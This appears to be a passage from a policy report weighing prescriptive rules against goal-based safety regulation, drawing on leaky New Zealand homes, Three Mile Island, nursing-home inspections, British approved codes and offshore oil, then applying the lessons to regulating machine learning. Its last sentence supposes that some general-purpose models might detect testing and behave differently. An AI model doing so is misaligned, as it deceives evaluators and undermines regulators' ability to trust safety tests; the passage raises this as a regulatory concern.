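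From the mid-1990s, owners found that rain was getting into new houses and rotting their frames. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 42,000 homes were affected, with a range from 22,000 to 89,000. They put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

A government review in 2002 found that the objectives lacked detail and that both private certifiers and local authorities had inspected inadequately. Another review a year later found that builders had used their new freedom to adopt cheap, untested methods. The political scientist Peter May blamed a "race to the bottom". Private certifiers were a weak link in accountability, and some local authorities avoided strict enforcement to attract developers.

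A fashion for Mediterranean-style houses with plaster finishes and growing demand for flats also contributed to the problem. Detailed guidance was partly at fault too. In the 1990s New Zealand's official "acceptable solutions", which the law treated as meeting the code, began to allow untreated pine for wall frames. Untreated pine rots quickly when wet, so a small leak did much more damage. A builder who followed this guidance exactly could still have built a house that rotted.

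The crisis is stronger evidence against weak inspection than against goal-based regulation. Detailed rules would not necessarily have prevented it. Thousands of flats in coastal British Columbia, Canada, leaked and rotted in the same period under a building code that was still largely prescriptive. May accepted that New Zealand would have had problems under its old system, but thought that officials would probably have found and dealt with them before they became a crisis. The two government reviews identified the new system's weaknesses but did not recommend returning to very detailed rules.

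### Where prescription failed and where it worked

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators reduced the emergency cooling because their instruments suggested that the system contained too much water, and they had been trained never to let it overfill. Decker reports that a presidential inquiry concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons" and that training did not put enough emphasis on the principles of reactor safety.

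A light on the control panel also misled the operators, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. Operators at another American plant had been misled in a similar way 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed on the lesson effectively. A better rule or indicator might have prevented the accident. The inquiry's finding therefore supports teaching people the reasons for their procedures, but does not show that a plant would be safer without detailed procedures.

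Nursing homes provide a clearer example of rules that defeated their own purpose. The criminologist John Braithwaite compared Australia, which adopted 31 broad standards in the late 1980s, with American states, most of which had more than 1,000 rules. In Illinois, inspectors counted the pictures on the walls, presumably to check that a home felt like a home. Before an inspection, staff tore pages out of magazines and taped them above residents' beds. Homes also had to record how many residents attended activities, so some staff wheeled in people who were asleep.

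Braithwaite judged that the Australian approach worked better. His result may not apply to physical safety, because the two countries differ in more than their rules and a homely atmosphere is harder to specify than a safe machine. But if a measure is easier to fake than to achieve, staff will probably find a way to fake it.

Road safety is the best-known success of prescriptive rules. Hopkins cites evidence that police campaigns against speeding and drunk driving significantly reduce deaths. Drivers know the limits, police can measure speed and alcohol, and offenders face penalties even if they hurt no one. Hopkins also cites good evidence that American workplace accidents fell after 1971, when inspectors began to penalise every violation they found. Prescriptive regimes that relied mainly on persuasion were less effective, so the way regulators enforce rules may account for much of their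 benefit.

From 1995 to 1998, the American state of Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. Local drivers changed their behaviour little in the short term, but some visitors drove faster and more recklessly. Police and drivers disagreed about what the law allowed, and disputed cases overloaded the courts. Local drivers may have done well because they already shared an idea of what was safe, which developers and owners of ML components have had much less time to form.

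### What reviews say about approved codes

Britain has used approved codes for half a century, but no published study appears to show whether they reduce injuries. HSE believes that codes stop firms from doing too much, inspectors from being over-zealous and advisers from overselling their services. Professor Löfstedt's 2011 review, which led HSE to withdraw its general code on risk assessment, found that safety regulations were broadly fit for purpose. It also found that small firms were confused about what was "reasonably practicable", and cited estimates that they spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large organisations did.

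HSE had 53 approved codes in 2011, and lawyers who represent injured people criticised its redrafting of them. In *Consultation on proposed new draft Approved Code of Practice* (2013), APIL complained that the draft code on workplace conditions replaced precise advice with vague wording. For example, the draft changed the advice to clean floors at least once a week to "regularly". It also dropped a reminder to carry out risk assessments, and APIL feared that employers who read only the code would overlook that duty.

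APIL's own example shows a weakness of the precise version. A worker broke his kneecap when he slipped on dust in a room that his employer cleaned once a week, and the court found that the employer had broken the law. The employer appears to have met the old code's clear minimum of weekly floor cleaning, but that was not enough for that room. APIL's members also have an interest in precise codes, because a clear breach makes a compensation claim easier to win.

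The effect of codes would be difficult to measure by comparing accident rates in activities with and without them. HSE approves a code only if, among other conditions, there is clear evidence of a significant or widespread problem. Activities with codes will therefore tend to be more dangerous than those without, even if every code saves lives. A fairer test would introduce a new code in some regions a year before others and compare the change in injuries.

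Britain's overall record does not settle the question either, because the effect of goals and codes is hard to separate from other changes. Deaths of employees in workplace accidents have fallen by more than 80% since 1974, but mining and heavy industry have also shrunk. Enforcement has changed greatly too. HSE's inspectors made 481,000 inspections in 1975 and 246,000 in 1985, but inspected only 23,470 premises in 2013–14, according to *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* (Almond and Esbester, 2018).

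Codes and similar guidance can accumulate, as they did in Australia. Deighton-Smith, in *Process and performance-based regulation*, argues that guidance becomes "quasi-compulsory" when an employer that departs from it must prove that its own method was as safe. Goals were supposed to simplify the law, but one set of workplace regulations in New South Wales referred to 35 separate standards. People had to buy many such standards, which were generally not written to be used as law.

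Deighton-Smith also cites the state of Victoria, which in 2001 required every food business, including corner cafés, to write its own food safety plan. Owners complained about the paperwork and could not tell whether their plans would be good enough, so the government issued templates, which most owners barely changed. He concluded that the risks were similar enough for the state to have specified the controls itself.

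### How strong the comparative evidence is

For its 2018 report, the Transportation Research Board appointed a committee of 14 people from universities, industry, regulators and an environmental group. They met five times in a year and studied the pipeline and offshore oil industries in four countries, relying on published research and on briefings from regulators, companies and unions. The committee concluded that claims about the merits of each type of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking.

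The report finds that management-based regulation seems to have reduced risks in some settings. But the effect may fade as firms deal with the easy problems and planning turns into paperwork, which some offshore workers call "pencil-whipping". A study of American rules on hazardous chemicals found that some small firms stored chemicals elsewhere, sometimes in unsafe conditions, to stay below the regulatory threshold.

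Decker wrote three British case studies, on workplace safety, food and solicitors, using published material and conversations with the regulators. Regulators know their systems well but have reasons to defend them, and Decker does not report interviewing the firms they regulate. In 2011 the solicitors' regulator replaced many detailed rules with ten principles and a set of outcomes, though its handbook was still more than 400 pages in 2014. The regulator reported some innovation, especially by new firms, but said that some lawyers treated its optional examples of good behaviour as rules.

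Both studies look mainly at regimes that attracted study, often because of a disaster or a major reform, and give less attention to those that run without major incident. Decker also warns that a fair assessment must compare a regime with what would have happened under the alternative, which nobody can observe directly. These cases are therefore better evidence of how a regime can fail than of which type is safest on average.

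### How far the cases apply to machine learning

Machine learning shares some of the features that caused trouble in these cases. Its methods are new, like some of the New Zealand wall systems, and existing tests may not suit them. A benchmark score resembles the Class 0 rating, which measured a real property of a panel but did not show how the whole wall would behave. A regulator that writes a benchmark into a code should ask what evidence would make it withdraw the benchmark and how quickly it could do so.

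People who can assess the technology are also scarce. HSE had about one member of offshore staff for every 2.6 installations. At the same ratio, regulating 5,000 warehouses with driverless vehicles would take nearly 2,000 people, so HSE could not review each one the way it reviews an oil platform. Many warehouse owners are in a similar position to New Zealand's small builders, because they buy a product they cannot fully evaluate and may rely on a private assessor. They would probably treat an approved code as sufficient, as English designers treated Approved Document B, which is a strong reason to draft the code conservatively.

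Regulating the most advanced general-purpose models is more like regulating offshore oil. HSE's 2015 inspections covered 47 offshore operators, and even fewer companies build these models. A regulator could examine each company's safety plan in depth if it could hire enough specialists. The models' worst failures could also be rare and severe, so several years without a disaster would be little evidence that they are safe, as is true of an oil platform.

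A person-detector makes small errors often enough for its owner to count them. A supplier can test it thousands of times in a week, whereas researchers can burn only a few full-scale walls. The missed detections that owners would report under the specimen warehouse code could also reveal a weakness in the code itself. Offshore regulators, by contrast, have to rely on leaks and other warning signs that may be only loosely related to the next disaster.

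Software is also much easier to replace than cladding. A supplier can withdraw a faulty model from every warehouse in a day, provided that the owners can manage without it or have a safe earlier version. But one bad update could also put the same fault into thousands of vehicles overnight, a danger that builders do not face. Some general-purpose models might also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which a cladding panel cannot do, although its manufacturer can rig a fire test.
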